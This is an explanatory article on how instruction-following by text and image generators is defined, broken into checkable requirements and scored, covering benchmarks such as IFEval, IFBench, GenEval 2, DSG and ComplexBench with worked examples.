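# How instruction-following of text and image generators is measured and scored

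## What it means for a generator to follow an instruction

Instruction following is the ability of a generative AI system to produce the text or image its user asked for in a typed request, called a prompt. The output follows the instruction if it has everything the prompt asked for. Researchers also call this adherence or compliance. Those who work on images often call it "text-image alignment", a use of "alignment" unrelated to whether AI systems share human values.

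Text generators are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, note that this mainly teaches the model to continue text plausibly and does not guarantee that it will follow a request. For example, it might continue a customer's question with a second question from the same customer instead of an answer. So in the next stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, sometimes adding feedback from human raters.

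Most image generators now use diffusion or flow matching (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 2026). Both methods turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. Neither has a step that counts objects, so a prompt for four objects may well produce five.

A user might ask a text generator for a product description of 80 to 120 words that has no commas and uses the word "harbour" twice. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators with prompts such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows".

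A requirement is one thing the prompt asks for that someone can judge met or not met. Papers also call it a constraint, an atom, a criterion or a rubric item. Kamath and colleagues count seven in the bicycle prompt: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic, cows. The harbour prompt has four: the text must be the right length, contain no commas, use "harbour" twice and be a product description. The last is easy to forget, but a hundred words about the weather could meet the other three.

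All of these are explicit requirements. Requests also have implicit requirements, which anyone who knows the context would expect without being told. For example, the description shouldn't insult the product, and each bicycle should have two wheels.

A person can judge each requirement, but people are slow and cost money, so researchers mostly automate the work. A verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether an output meets a requirement. The verifier for commas is a single line of code. No such program exists for "keep the persona of a tour guide", an example from *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For requirements like that, researchers use a judge model, a language model that receives the output and the requirement and returns a verdict. For pictures, the judge is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text.

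*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. For generators, the dataset is a collection of prompts, and the metric scores the outputs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds that the task and metric together stand for some phenomenon that people care about. This causes trouble because a high score doesn't show whether they represent that phenomenon well.

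### Quality, accuracy, beauty and preference

An image can follow its prompt and still be bad. If the prompt asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, an image can meet all seven requirements even if every bicycle looks melted. Kamath and colleagues hired people to grade images, and only wanted to know whether each image matched its prompt. They also asked whether the objects were well formed, so that annotators could record complaints about the drawing separately. *DynEval* (2026), an evaluation framework for image generators, likewise treats the match with the text and the quality of the image as two things to assess.

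The same gap exists in text. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model maintains its performance on the core task when the prompt adds constraints, because added constraints can lower that performance. For example, a model told to avoid commas in a product description may write a less appealing one, and a verifier that checks for commas will still pass it.

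Accuracy is a different thing again, and here there is a clean experiment. Farajidizaji and Raina gave the same questions to five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of language models, under an ordinary instruction and under a perverse one: pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, give twice the correct number. They then took only the questions a model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, and counted how often it gave the correct answer again when the prompt asked for something else. On a set of middle-school reading questions the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 95.7% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so about 4% of the time. (Size didn't always help. On one set of arithmetic problems the largest model fell back on the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion one.)

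An ordinary accuracy test would have marked all of those answers correct. Few people want wrong answers to reading questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often these models fail everyday requests. They do show that a model can have a skill and still not use it as instructed.

Tests of other abilities can also end up measuring instruction following. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% of them require a specific output format, so a model that reasons well but formats its answer badly loses marks for reasoning. Conversely, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that tests of instruction following often fail to separate compliance from success at the task.

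With images, beauty is what most often gets mistaken for instruction-following. Many developers tune their generators with a reward model, a model trained to predict which images people will like. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user deliberately asks for something ugly. They had a model rewrite 300 ordinary photo captions to demand qualities that rating guides call bad, such as poor lighting or missing detail. They then scored two images against each rewritten prompt, one that followed it and one that ignored the demand for ugliness because it was made from the original caption. In three cases they print, the reward model HPSv3 gave a higher score to the image that ignored the demand. In the worst case, that image scored 11.56 and the one that followed the prompt scored 0.17. The researchers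 chose which cases to show, but a single one is enough to prove that the score doesn't measure adherence, since the ranking is backwards on any sensible reading of the prompt.

A reward model learns from people's judgments, which depend on the question they were asked. Mannering and colleagues reviewed the instructions behind the main preference datasets. The instruction for Pick-a-Pic users was "Click the image you personally prefer." For the HPD dataset, people ranked four images by weighing their own taste, the match with the text and the image quality together, so nobody can tell from a ranking how much of it was about the prompt.

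Their own study shows how much taste can affect a ranking. Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when both were real photographs or when they had been told to rank by fidelity and quality. The researchers then used the votes to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a number. More attractive synthetic faces rated about 124 points above less attractive real ones, while more attractive real faces rated only about 12 points above less attractive synthetic ones.

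That study covers only faces, and its participants saw no prompts, so it doesn't measure adherence. It's still a good reason not to read a preference leaderboard as a ranking of which generator follows instructions best. A company choosing a generator may want to know which one people prefer, but that is different from adherence. In a second experiment, the same researchers found that generators tuned on preference can override a prompt that explicitly asks for an unattractive face.

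### Define the concept, build an instrument, apply it

Social scientists have long faced this sort of problem. Political scientists, for example, want to score countries on democracy, even though nobody can observe it directly and people disagree about what it means. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out a framework for doing this and insisted on separating disputes about a concept from disputes about how to measure it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, applied the framework to generative AI. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, describe it as three steps: define the concept precisely, turn the definition into an instrument, and apply the instrument to data.

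The first step, called systematization, is to turn a broad idea with many meanings into one explicit definition, with a list of things to observe (the indicators) and a rule for combining them. Even "followed the harbour prompt" needs such a definition, because it leaves open whether "twice" means exactly twice or at least twice, whether "harbours" counts, and whether the mark in "$1,200" is a comma. The person who wrote the prompt can answer these questions without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues argue that a separate definition step is useful in large part because it lets in people who know the subject but don't build AI systems. Johnson and colleagues used this step to have members of three communities help write the rubrics (lists of requirements) for images of their own culture.

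Then someone has to build the instrument, which is everything used to produce the scores, including programs, judge models, guidelines for human annotators, and rules for combining results. This requires new decisions. A word counter must treat "hand-stitched" as one word or two, which decides whether a 120-word description passes. For the bicycles, someone must choose between using human annotators and using a vision-language model, and specify how either should treat a cow half out of the frame.

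Applying the instrument means running it on actual outputs, which somebody has to choose. Wallach and colleagues point out that the meaning of the resulting numbers depends partly on the population the outputs come from and how they are sampled. A generator's score on short prompts about bicycles and cows is evidence of how well it follows other short prompts with countable objects, but much weaker evidence of how well it would follow a page-long brief from an advertising agency.

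Wallach and colleagues add a further process to these, called interrogation, in which somebody checks whether the measurements are valid before anyone uses them. Keeping the steps separate helps show where a problem lies. Suppose a description is required to use "harbour" twice, a program counts three uses and fails it, and the writer objects. If the writer thinks "twice" means "at least twice", the dispute is about the definition, and debugging the program won't settle it. If everyone agreed on "exactly twice" but the program counted "harbourmaster" as a use, the program needs fixing.

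Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often appear to skip the first step and go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked which pairs of benchmarks rank the models alike. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. When the researchers sorted the tests only by whether a judge model scored them, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement at all. Instruction following wasn't one of the three subjects, so the finding applies to it only by analogy. The analogy seems good, since judge models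 do much of the scoring there too.

### Two definitions of success

Now suppose the generator returns four white bicycles in front of two plastic cows. Did it follow the prompt?

It met six requirements of seven, or 86%. It also failed, because the prompt said three cows. Someone who plans to touch up the picture by hand will care about the first answer, and someone whose software sends pictures straight to customers will care about the second. Both definitions are reasonable, and each gives rise to its own statistic. The requirement-level rate is the share of all individual requirements that the outputs met. The whole-prompt rate is the share of prompts for which the output met every requirement. Xu and colleagues write the second as a product. If each verdict *v* is 1 for met and 0 for not met, then a task with *k* requirements scores

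pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ

and a single zero makes the whole thing zero.

The share of individual requirements a generator meets can be much higher than the share of prompts it follows in full. Kamath and colleagues had people check images from eight generators, one requirement at a time. Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, met 85.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 35.8% of prompts. Both figures come from the same human judgments of the same images, which Qwen-Image generated from prompts that a language model had first expanded.

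The choice of rate can change which generator ranks higher. Without that expansion of the prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored higher than Flux.1-dev on individual requirements (67.8% to 67.0%) but lower on whole prompts (14.3% to 15.3%). Gaps that small could easily be noise, so they don't support any conclusion about the two generators. A report that a model "follows instructions 85% of the time" is close to meaningless unless the reader knows which rate it refers to.

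### From one verdict to a checklist

Itemised checking is fairly new. The older method was to ask people for one overall judgement, such as which of two responses is better or whether an image matches its caption. Images were also scored with automatic measures such as FID, which compares a whole batch of generated images with real ones, and CLIPScore, which gives one number for how well an image and a text match. *GenEval*, a 2023 benchmark, started from the premise that such measures are unsuited to fine-grained analysis or to judging a single image. If a prompt asks for cows and bicycles, for example, a low CLIPScore doesn't show which of them the generator got wrong.

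GenEval used an object detector to check which objects were in the picture, where they were and how many there were, and a second vision model, CLIP, to check each object's colour. *TIFA*, also from 2023, split each prompt into questions for a model to answer about the image, about 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. Text benchmarks also began checking instructions part by part at about the same time. Xu and colleagues trace this development from IFEval, which in 2023 introduced 25 types of constraint that a program can check, through InFoBench, which broke each instruction into yes/no requirements for a judge model, to recent benchmarks with rubrics written by people.

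Human grading changed too, and Kamath and colleagues used both the old and new methods in one paper. To re-examine the old GenEval prompts, they asked three annotators per image whether it matched the prompt, yes or no, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images. For their own prompts, which had more requirements, they replaced that question with a checklist that had one box for each requirement. In a pilot on 200 images, the three annotators agreed 91% of the time, and the researchers decided that one annotator per image was enough.

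## Breaking a request into requirements that can be checked

Someone has to choose the prompts and write the checklist items before anyone can fill in the checklist. Mistakes in either step can raise or lower a generator's score even though the generator hasn't changed.

### Where the prompts come from

Templates are the easiest source of prompts with checkable requirements. A program fills the gaps in a fixed sentence, so the requirements are known in advance and the researcher controls how hard each prompt is. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 sorting trials on 20 tables this way. Each prompt names a column, and the model must return the top rows word for word. This leaves little room to dispute whether an answer is correct, but the prompts bear little resemblance to what most people type. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,060 image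 prompts from ten existing collections. One prompt, strung together from a list of relations, includes "person at table. person has face. person wear shirt. person wear shirt".

Prompts from real users are often messy. Two hundred of the 1,060 prompts came from people using image generators, including one who wanted a "furry caterpillar, pupa, screaming evil face, demon, fangs, red hands". On prompts from the older TIFA benchmark, the best of three vision-language models gave the same answers as human raters to 87.9% of questions about the images. On the real users' prompts, it matched the raters on 47.6%. Cho and colleagues attribute much of the gap to questions such as whether a city is "highly detailed", on which the raters also disagreed.

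Usage data can help researchers decide what to test. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, wrote 4,000 image prompts, half Chinese and half English. Half of the prompts don't test lettering, and for those they matched the mix of subjects to real traffic and sampled each language separately instead of translating. Portraits made up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts, while no subject exceeded 11% of the English ones. The English prompts more often tested whether a generator could leave something out.

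Few researchers use logs unedited. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) started with several million instructions from online logs and standard language tasks, and ended with 1,000 Chinese prompts after models and annotators removed or revised the unreasonable ones. A benchmark "from real users" may therefore contain few requests exactly as users typed them.

Prompts are clearer when people are paid to write them. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had experts write 1,645 prompts and steered them away from ambiguous intentions. The team kept a prompt only if a model had failed it, so the test is hard, and a model's failure rate on it is not its failure rate on ordinary requests.

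Models can write prompts too, at almost no cost, but they may change a requirement while making it sound natural. Xu and colleagues had a model work each constraint into a conversation, and a program then discarded the task if any number or quoted phrase had changed. That check catches a word limit that changes from 120 to 100 but would miss a "must" that becomes "ideally".

Many benchmarks mix these sources, and a prompt may come from one and its requirements from another. For two of its categories, FIREBENCH takes 200 existing prompts and uses GPT-5 to add the requirements and the rubrics for grading them.

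### What belongs on the list

Cho and colleagues set four requirements for a list of questions about an image. Each question should be atomic, covering the smallest possible unit, because a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" doesn't show whether the motorcycle is missing or the wrong color. The list should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, contain no duplicates, and record which questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes.

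The same rules apply to text. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) allows each factual claim in only one criterion, because a duplicate would penalize the model twice for one error. It also requires a rubric to be complete enough that any response passing all of it is a good answer. The harbour rubric from earlier would not meet this requirement without its fourth item, that the text be a product description.

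Automatic methods have often broken these rules. Experts examined the questions that three methods generated for 30 prompts and judged 78.5% of TIFA's questions atomic and 65.4% unique. Only 3.9% of VQ²A's questions were atomic, because it generated open questions, such as what a person is standing next to, which can have several correct answers. For the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), the method Cho and colleagues propose, 96.5% of questions were atomic and 97.5% were unique.

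DSG is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed sentences by breaking them into simple propositions. It first uses a language model to turn the prompt into short tuples, with one term for an object, two for an object and its attribute, and three for a relation between two objects. In a second step, the model rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question, and in a third it lists which questions depend on which. The researchers found that three separate steps worked better than one, since each step could include more than 20 worked examples instead of fewer than 10.

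Applied to "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the method would give something like this:

| | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there bicycles? | |
| 2 | Are the bicycles white? | 1 |
| 3 | Are there four bicycles? | 1 |
| 4 | Are there cows? | |
| 5 | Are the cows plastic? | 4 |
| 6 | Are there three cows? | 4 |
| 7 | Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | 1 and 4 |

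### When there is no bicycle

If the generator returns three plastic cows in an empty field, the answer to question 1 is no, and question 2 has no sensible answer. A judge model will still answer question 2 if asked. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a model answered that an image contained no bike and then that the stop sign was below the bike.

If the judge says yes to questions 2 and 7 in this way, the empty field scores five out of seven, or 71%. DSG counts every dependent question as a no once its parent fails, which leaves yes answers only to the three questions about cows and a score of 43%. Dropping the dependent questions instead leaves four questions, three of which get a yes, so the score is 75%.

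Dropping the requirements that depend on a missing object can give a worse image a higher score. An image of four red bicycles behind three plastic cows would meet five of the seven requirements, or 71%, and score lower than the image with no bicycles. If those requirements count as failures instead, a single missing object loses four points, which is close to the double penalty that the rule against duplicates is supposed to prevent. Still, the prompt specified the bicycles' color, number and position, and the image without bicycles meets none of these.

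Cho and colleagues compared all three treatments with human answers to the same questions. Counting dependent questions as failures matched people's answers 73.8% of the time, dropping them 71.4%, and ignoring the dependencies 65.2%. They conclude that people take dependencies into account implicitly. But they had asked their annotators to mark a question invalid when its object was missing, so part of the gain could come from the instructions. The choice of treatment made almost no difference to how well the average score tracked people's overall ratings of an image from 1 to 5. Dependencies matter most to someone who wants to know what a generator got wrong. They can't change the whole-prompt rate, because an image without bicycles fails the prompt however the dependent questions are scored.

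### Levels, branches and rubrics written by hand

Text requests can be much longer, and three benchmarks show different ways to organise their requirements.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. Its 820 instructions cover five kinds of constraint (content, situation, style, format and example) and a mixed group. Models drafted many of the added constraints, and people selected or corrected them. Two annotators then checked that each added constraint was valid, and a third settled disagreements.

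Adding constraints step by step is meant to show the point at which a model stops following them all. It also makes the requirements easier to identify. On 100 sampled cases, a judge model agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time when it saw every earlier version of the instruction, and 79% when it saw only the final version. But the steps don't all add the same difficulty. "Chinese" and "before 1990" each rule out a definite set of films. One of the situation constraints, "I have a small child at home", adds no explicit demand, so the judge has to decide whether advice on working from home took the child into account. *CFBench* similarly argues that the number of constraints is too simple a measure of difficulty.

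FollowBench's constraints all apply at once. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, which adds two other structures. In a chain, the model must do several tasks in order, such as giving the year the Mona Lisa was painted, then its background, then its impact. In a selection, the model must work out which branch applies. One prompt asks for a description of a painting, in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, so the correct answer is in Chinese. Chains and selections can also be nested inside one another.

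To see whether real requests have this structure, the researchers sampled 300 instructions from ordinary users of a chat service and 300 from business and research users. The ordinary users' instructions were fairly simple in structure, while the professional ones included selections and nesting. How realistic the benchmark is therefore depends on which users' requests it is compared with.

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions, all written by hand. Its scoring rule resembles DSG's. If *r* is the verdict on a question *q* (1 for yes, 0 for no), the final verdict is

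*r*′(*q*) = *r*(*q*) × the product of *r*(*p*) over every question *p* that *q* depends on

so one failed prerequisite turns everything that depends on it to zero. In a selection, every question about a branch depends on having chosen the right one. In a chain, every question about a task depends on the task before it. The researchers had people compare 500 pairs of responses. Scores with this rule agreed with people's choices on 61.4% of the pairs, and scores without it on 57.4%.

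The rule makes sense for selections but can be harsh for chains. A model that gets the year of the Mona Lisa wrong may still describe the background well, yet the rule counts that description as a failure.

Wen and colleagues' annotators made the first branch of two-branch selections the correct one about 70% of the time, so a model could have scored well by always taking the first. To correct this, the researchers wrote more versions with different conditions (replacing the Mona Lisa with a painting of a galloping horse, for example) until each position was correct equally often.

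In AdvancedIF, the expert who writes a prompt also writes its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which then goes through several rounds of human review. He et al. chose this process so that the rubric would match what the prompt's author meant. The benchmark has 402 single requests, averaging 7.4 criteria each; 736 conversations, averaging 6.1; and 507 conversations that also include a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), averaging 9.8. In the conversations, the rubric covers only the final response.

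Expert rubrics sometimes combine several requirements in one criterion. In a rubric that He and colleagues print for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, a single criterion requires the response to have sections and each trail name to be a header in bold, italics and underline. The sample response used only bold and failed, but the verdict alone doesn't show which part was missing.

### How the list goes wrong

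A requirement may be too vague to judge. Real users ask for images that are "elegant" or "8k", and even careful raters can't settle whether a picture is elegant. The direct way to find such requirements is to have several people judge the same outputs and look for requirements on which they disagree. Rules for writing criteria can prevent some of them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects "the response must be accurate" but accepts a criterion that requires exactly three examples. It also requires each criterion to contain the answer. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is bad because it doesn't name Ottawa, so a judge could wrongly pass a response that names Toronto.

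Contradictory requirements distort scores more. If a prompt asks for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten, every generator fails it, which lowers the whole-prompt rate regardless of how capable the generators are. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, planted conflicts in 100 otherwise consistent instructions and asked models whether each instruction contained one. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an F1 score (which balances missed conflicts against false alarms) of 91.5%. A model is therefore a useful first filter if it is asked to look for conflicts. When simply told to carry out the conflicting instructions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases.

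Some conflicts between instructions are a matter of degree. Annotators for *ConInstruct* revised pairs such as "brief" and "150–200 words" because it is unclear whether 150 words is brief. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) distinguishes hard conflicts, which are outright contradictions, from soft conflicts, in which the instructions are only difficult to follow together. It estimates soft conflict with a score for each pair of instructions.

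Checking requirements in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, a prompt might ask for a text of at least 40 words, in at most four sentences, with no sentence over nine words. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together are impossible, because four sentences of nine words make only 36. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests models that write about videos, includes 30 such three-way conflicts among its 100 conflicting prompts. The remedy is to check each new requirement against the full list. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to check whether each addition conflicts with the existing requirements or makes the whole set nearly impossible to satisfy, and rewrites any that fail.

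Omissions are harder to spot because a reader sees only what is on the list. One way to find them is to compare the list with a reference written by people. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently write a version of each reference from the instruction alone, so that no response could influence them. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, and a final pass removed contradictions and overlaps. Recall is the share of reference items that a model's rubric covers, and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's items that match nothing in the reference. Suppose a model writes five items for the harbour prompt. Three match items in the four-item human reference, and the other two, about sounding persuasive and mentioning the sea, match nothing. The model's recall is 75% and its hallucination rate is 40%.

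Models are poor at writing rubrics. Zhang and colleagues asked judge models to pick the better of two responses, and accuracy was about 27 points higher with human-written rubrics than with the models' own. The researchers had selected pairs in which the worse response was likely to look impressive, so the gap on ordinary prompts may be smaller. Much of the trouble was with implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Training improves models' rubrics in general. After *AdvancedIF* trained a model on thousands of expert rubrics, the F1 score for the match between the model's rubrics and the experts' rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

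*Rubricon* (2026) uses another method, which needs no reference. A model writes responses meant to satisfy the current rubric, and any defects the rubric missed are turned into new criteria. The method also removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can meet. If the harbour rubric lacked its fourth item, the model might well write about the weather, and anyone who read the text would see what was missing.

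Finally, a prompt may be impossible to satisfy even if no two requirements visibly clash. The most convincing check is to produce an answer that works. *CFBench*'s annotators prepared an ideal response for every prompt, and ComplexBench's had to confirm that at least one reasonable answer existed. Xu and colleagues automated the check by keeping only tasks that a strong model solved within eight tries. This filter ensures that the remaining tasks are possible, but it also removes some of the hardest fair ones because that model couldn't solve them.

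## Checking text with programs

Once someone has split a request into requirements, the least expensive way to check one is with a verifier. This program takes the response and any settings the requirement needs, such as a number or a word, and returns true or false. It uses almost no compute and gives the same verdict every time, and anyone who disputes the verdict can read the code.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three requirements drawn from 25 types, which cover length, keywords, letter counts, capitals, punctuation, the language of the response, and formatting such as bullet points. In a typical prompt, the model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at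 least three highlighted sections. This example appears in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test in a UK government software library.

Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by adding random requirements to simple tasks such as "write an essay". They used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited every prompt by hand. Without varied wording, a high score might only mean that a model had learned one phrasing.

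### The harbour prompt, checked literally

The harbour prompt asks for a product description of 80 to 120 words that has no commas and uses "harbour" twice. This response passes:

> The Tidewater duffel suits weekends by the water. Its waxed canvas keeps rain off your clothes and a wide brass zip opens the whole top so you can pack without digging. Two outer pockets hold a phone and a ferry ticket. The padded strap sits flat on your shoulder during the long walk from the station to the harbour. A separate compartment inside holds wet shoes. The bag comes in navy or sand and has a ten-year guarantee.

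A program that splits the text at spaces counts 91 words, no commas and two uses of "harbour", so all three checks return true.

Suppose the sixth sentence were "It comes in navy, sand or grey and carries a ten-year guarantee." The response would still pass the length and keyword checks, but it would fail the comma check and therefore the prompt as a whole. That result is correct, and a tired human grader could easily have missed the comma.

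Suppose a model is told to write a description without commas, and a program checks the response. If the model puts the line "Sure, here is your description:" above a description with no commas, the program finds the comma after "Sure" and fails the description.

IFEval deals with this by computing two verdicts. The strict check runs the verifier on the response exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check runs it on eight versions of the response and passes the requirement if any version passes:

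loose(response, requirement) = true if check(version *t* of the response, requirement) is true for at least one *t*

The versions come from removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Each of these three edits can be applied or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the unedited one. Deleting the first line removes "Sure," and the description passes. Removing asterisks helps when a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold.

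The loose check also passes some responses that should fail. A 125-word description is too long, but if it ends with a ten-word slogan on its own line, deleting that line cuts it to 115 words and it passes. Different versions of a response can also satisfy different requirements. If the slogan contains the second "harbour", the response can pass the length check without the slogan and the keyword check with it, even though no single version meets both requirements. Zhou and colleagues recognised the problem with word counts and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. In their tests, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. For PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%.

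Some literal mistakes remain in all eight versions. For example, if the description opened with "Harbour weekends need a good bag", a case-sensitive program wouldn't count "Harbour" as a use of "harbour".

*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, compared its program's verdicts with those of a human annotator, who judged 100 sampled cases without seeing the program's results. The annotator agreed with all 53 passes but found that eight of the 47 failed responses, about one in six, met the requirement. In one of these eight cases, the program's word list lacked some valid forms of Portuguese connectives. Because the sample included only 53 passes, a false-pass rate of a few percent could have gone unnoticed. Still, a verifier of this sort probably understates how well models do.

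### New requirements after IFEval

IFEval is now saturated. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5's accuracy on it at 95.9%, and Xu and colleagues describe frontier models as near perfect on it. When scores are this high, a difference of a point or two may come from a few odd prompts or faulty checks rather than a difference in ability.

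High scores may also mean that models have learned to follow only these 25 types of instruction, rather than precise instructions in general. Some developers generate training data from IFEval's list. To test whether models can follow unfamiliar instructions, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, described in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Its 300 prompts use 58 new types of requirement, some suggested by people who use language models and others written to test core skills. The team kept only those that a Python function could check. The requirements include putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, writing every *N*th word in French, and never starting two consecutive words with the same letter.

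The researchers attached most of these requirements to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had people check that each pairing made sense. They also wrote 29 types for training, called IFTrain, that are separate from the 58 test types. A developer can therefore train a model on IFTrain and use IFBench to see whether the skill carries over to new types of requirements.

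Skill at following IFEval's types of instructions carried over poorly to IFBench in the models that Pyatkin and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its specific types of instructions rather than the general skill of following instructions.

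The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't by itself prove that familiarity matters, because the researchers deliberately chose hard requirements for IFBench. Using only words whose lengths are prime numbers is harder than avoiding commas, however familiar it is. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they added more of IFEval's requirement types to a model's training, its IFEval score rose while its IFBench score changed much less. In another experiment, they trained and tested models on the same types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range. If changing the numbers is enough to lower a score, familiarity must account for some of the gap.

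Scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 each had 82.9%. The top score was barely higher than in May, when Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported a best of 82.9%.

In May, three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The gap is surprising because one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that this kind of instruction following overlaps little with the coding and tool use that most labs train for. He may be right, but there is a less flattering explanation for some of the high scores, discussed below.

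### A grammar for requirements

IFEval and IFBench define their types one by one, each with its own check. *LexInstructEval* (2025), from researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and a university in Beijing, instead defines a small formal language for requirements and a single engine that checks anything written in it. Every requirement has three parts:

- The procedure is a path to the text in question. Each step names a level (paragraph, line, sentence, word, letter and so on) and an operation: select the *N*th item, take everything before or after it, take what lies between items, or count them.
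- The relation is a comparison, such as "equals", "is greater than", "contains" or "starts with".
- The value is the number or text to compare with.

Suppose the last sentence of the duffel description must contain "harbour". The procedure is "sentence, select the last", the relation is "contains", and the value is "harbour". The engine first isolates the sentence "Leave the office on Friday and be at the harbour by dusk." It then determines what to compare, which here is the sentence itself. Finally, it applies the relation and returns true. If the sentence instead had to have more than ten words, the procedure would have another step, "word, count". The second stage would produce the number 12, which the engine would compare with 10.

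The grammar that generates requirements prevents some nonsensical ones before anyone writes a prompt. Numerical relations work only with counts, so the grammar can't produce a requirement that a sentence be greater than five. When a requirement applies to every paragraph, the text fails it if any one paragraph does.

The engine agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 sampled cases. The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese, and the team wrote the two sets separately instead of translating. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models tested in 2025, with 70.2% under a strict check. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from a loose check, rising from 50.9% to 59.1%. For the two models the researchers examined closely, adding a step to one requirement's path usually hurt performance more than adding another simple requirement.

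The language compares text with a fixed value, so it doesn't seem able to express the IFBench requirement that the last word of each sentence be the first word of the next, which requires comparing two parts of the response with each other.

### What programs can and cannot check

A program can check a requirement if someone can write down in advance, as a rule about the text, what counts as meeting it. In practice there are degrees:

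| Requirement | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| No commas; exactly five bullet points; ends with a given phrase | Yes, from the characters alone |
| At most four sentences; starts with a verb; is in German | Usually, but the program needs rules or a language tool that can make mistakes |
| Lists European capitals north of 45 degrees, sorted by latitude | Yes, if someone has stored the correct answer |
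| Keeps a persona; suits a child; is a product description | No |

Counting sentences is harder than it seems. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop will count "Dr. Lee arrived." as two.

The last row covers much of what people want. In the part of COMPLEXIF that uses written rubrics, programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 items, about a fifth, and a judge model checks the rest. Xu and colleagues designed that part around open-ended requirements such as tone and audience, so the share that programs can check may differ for ordinary requests.

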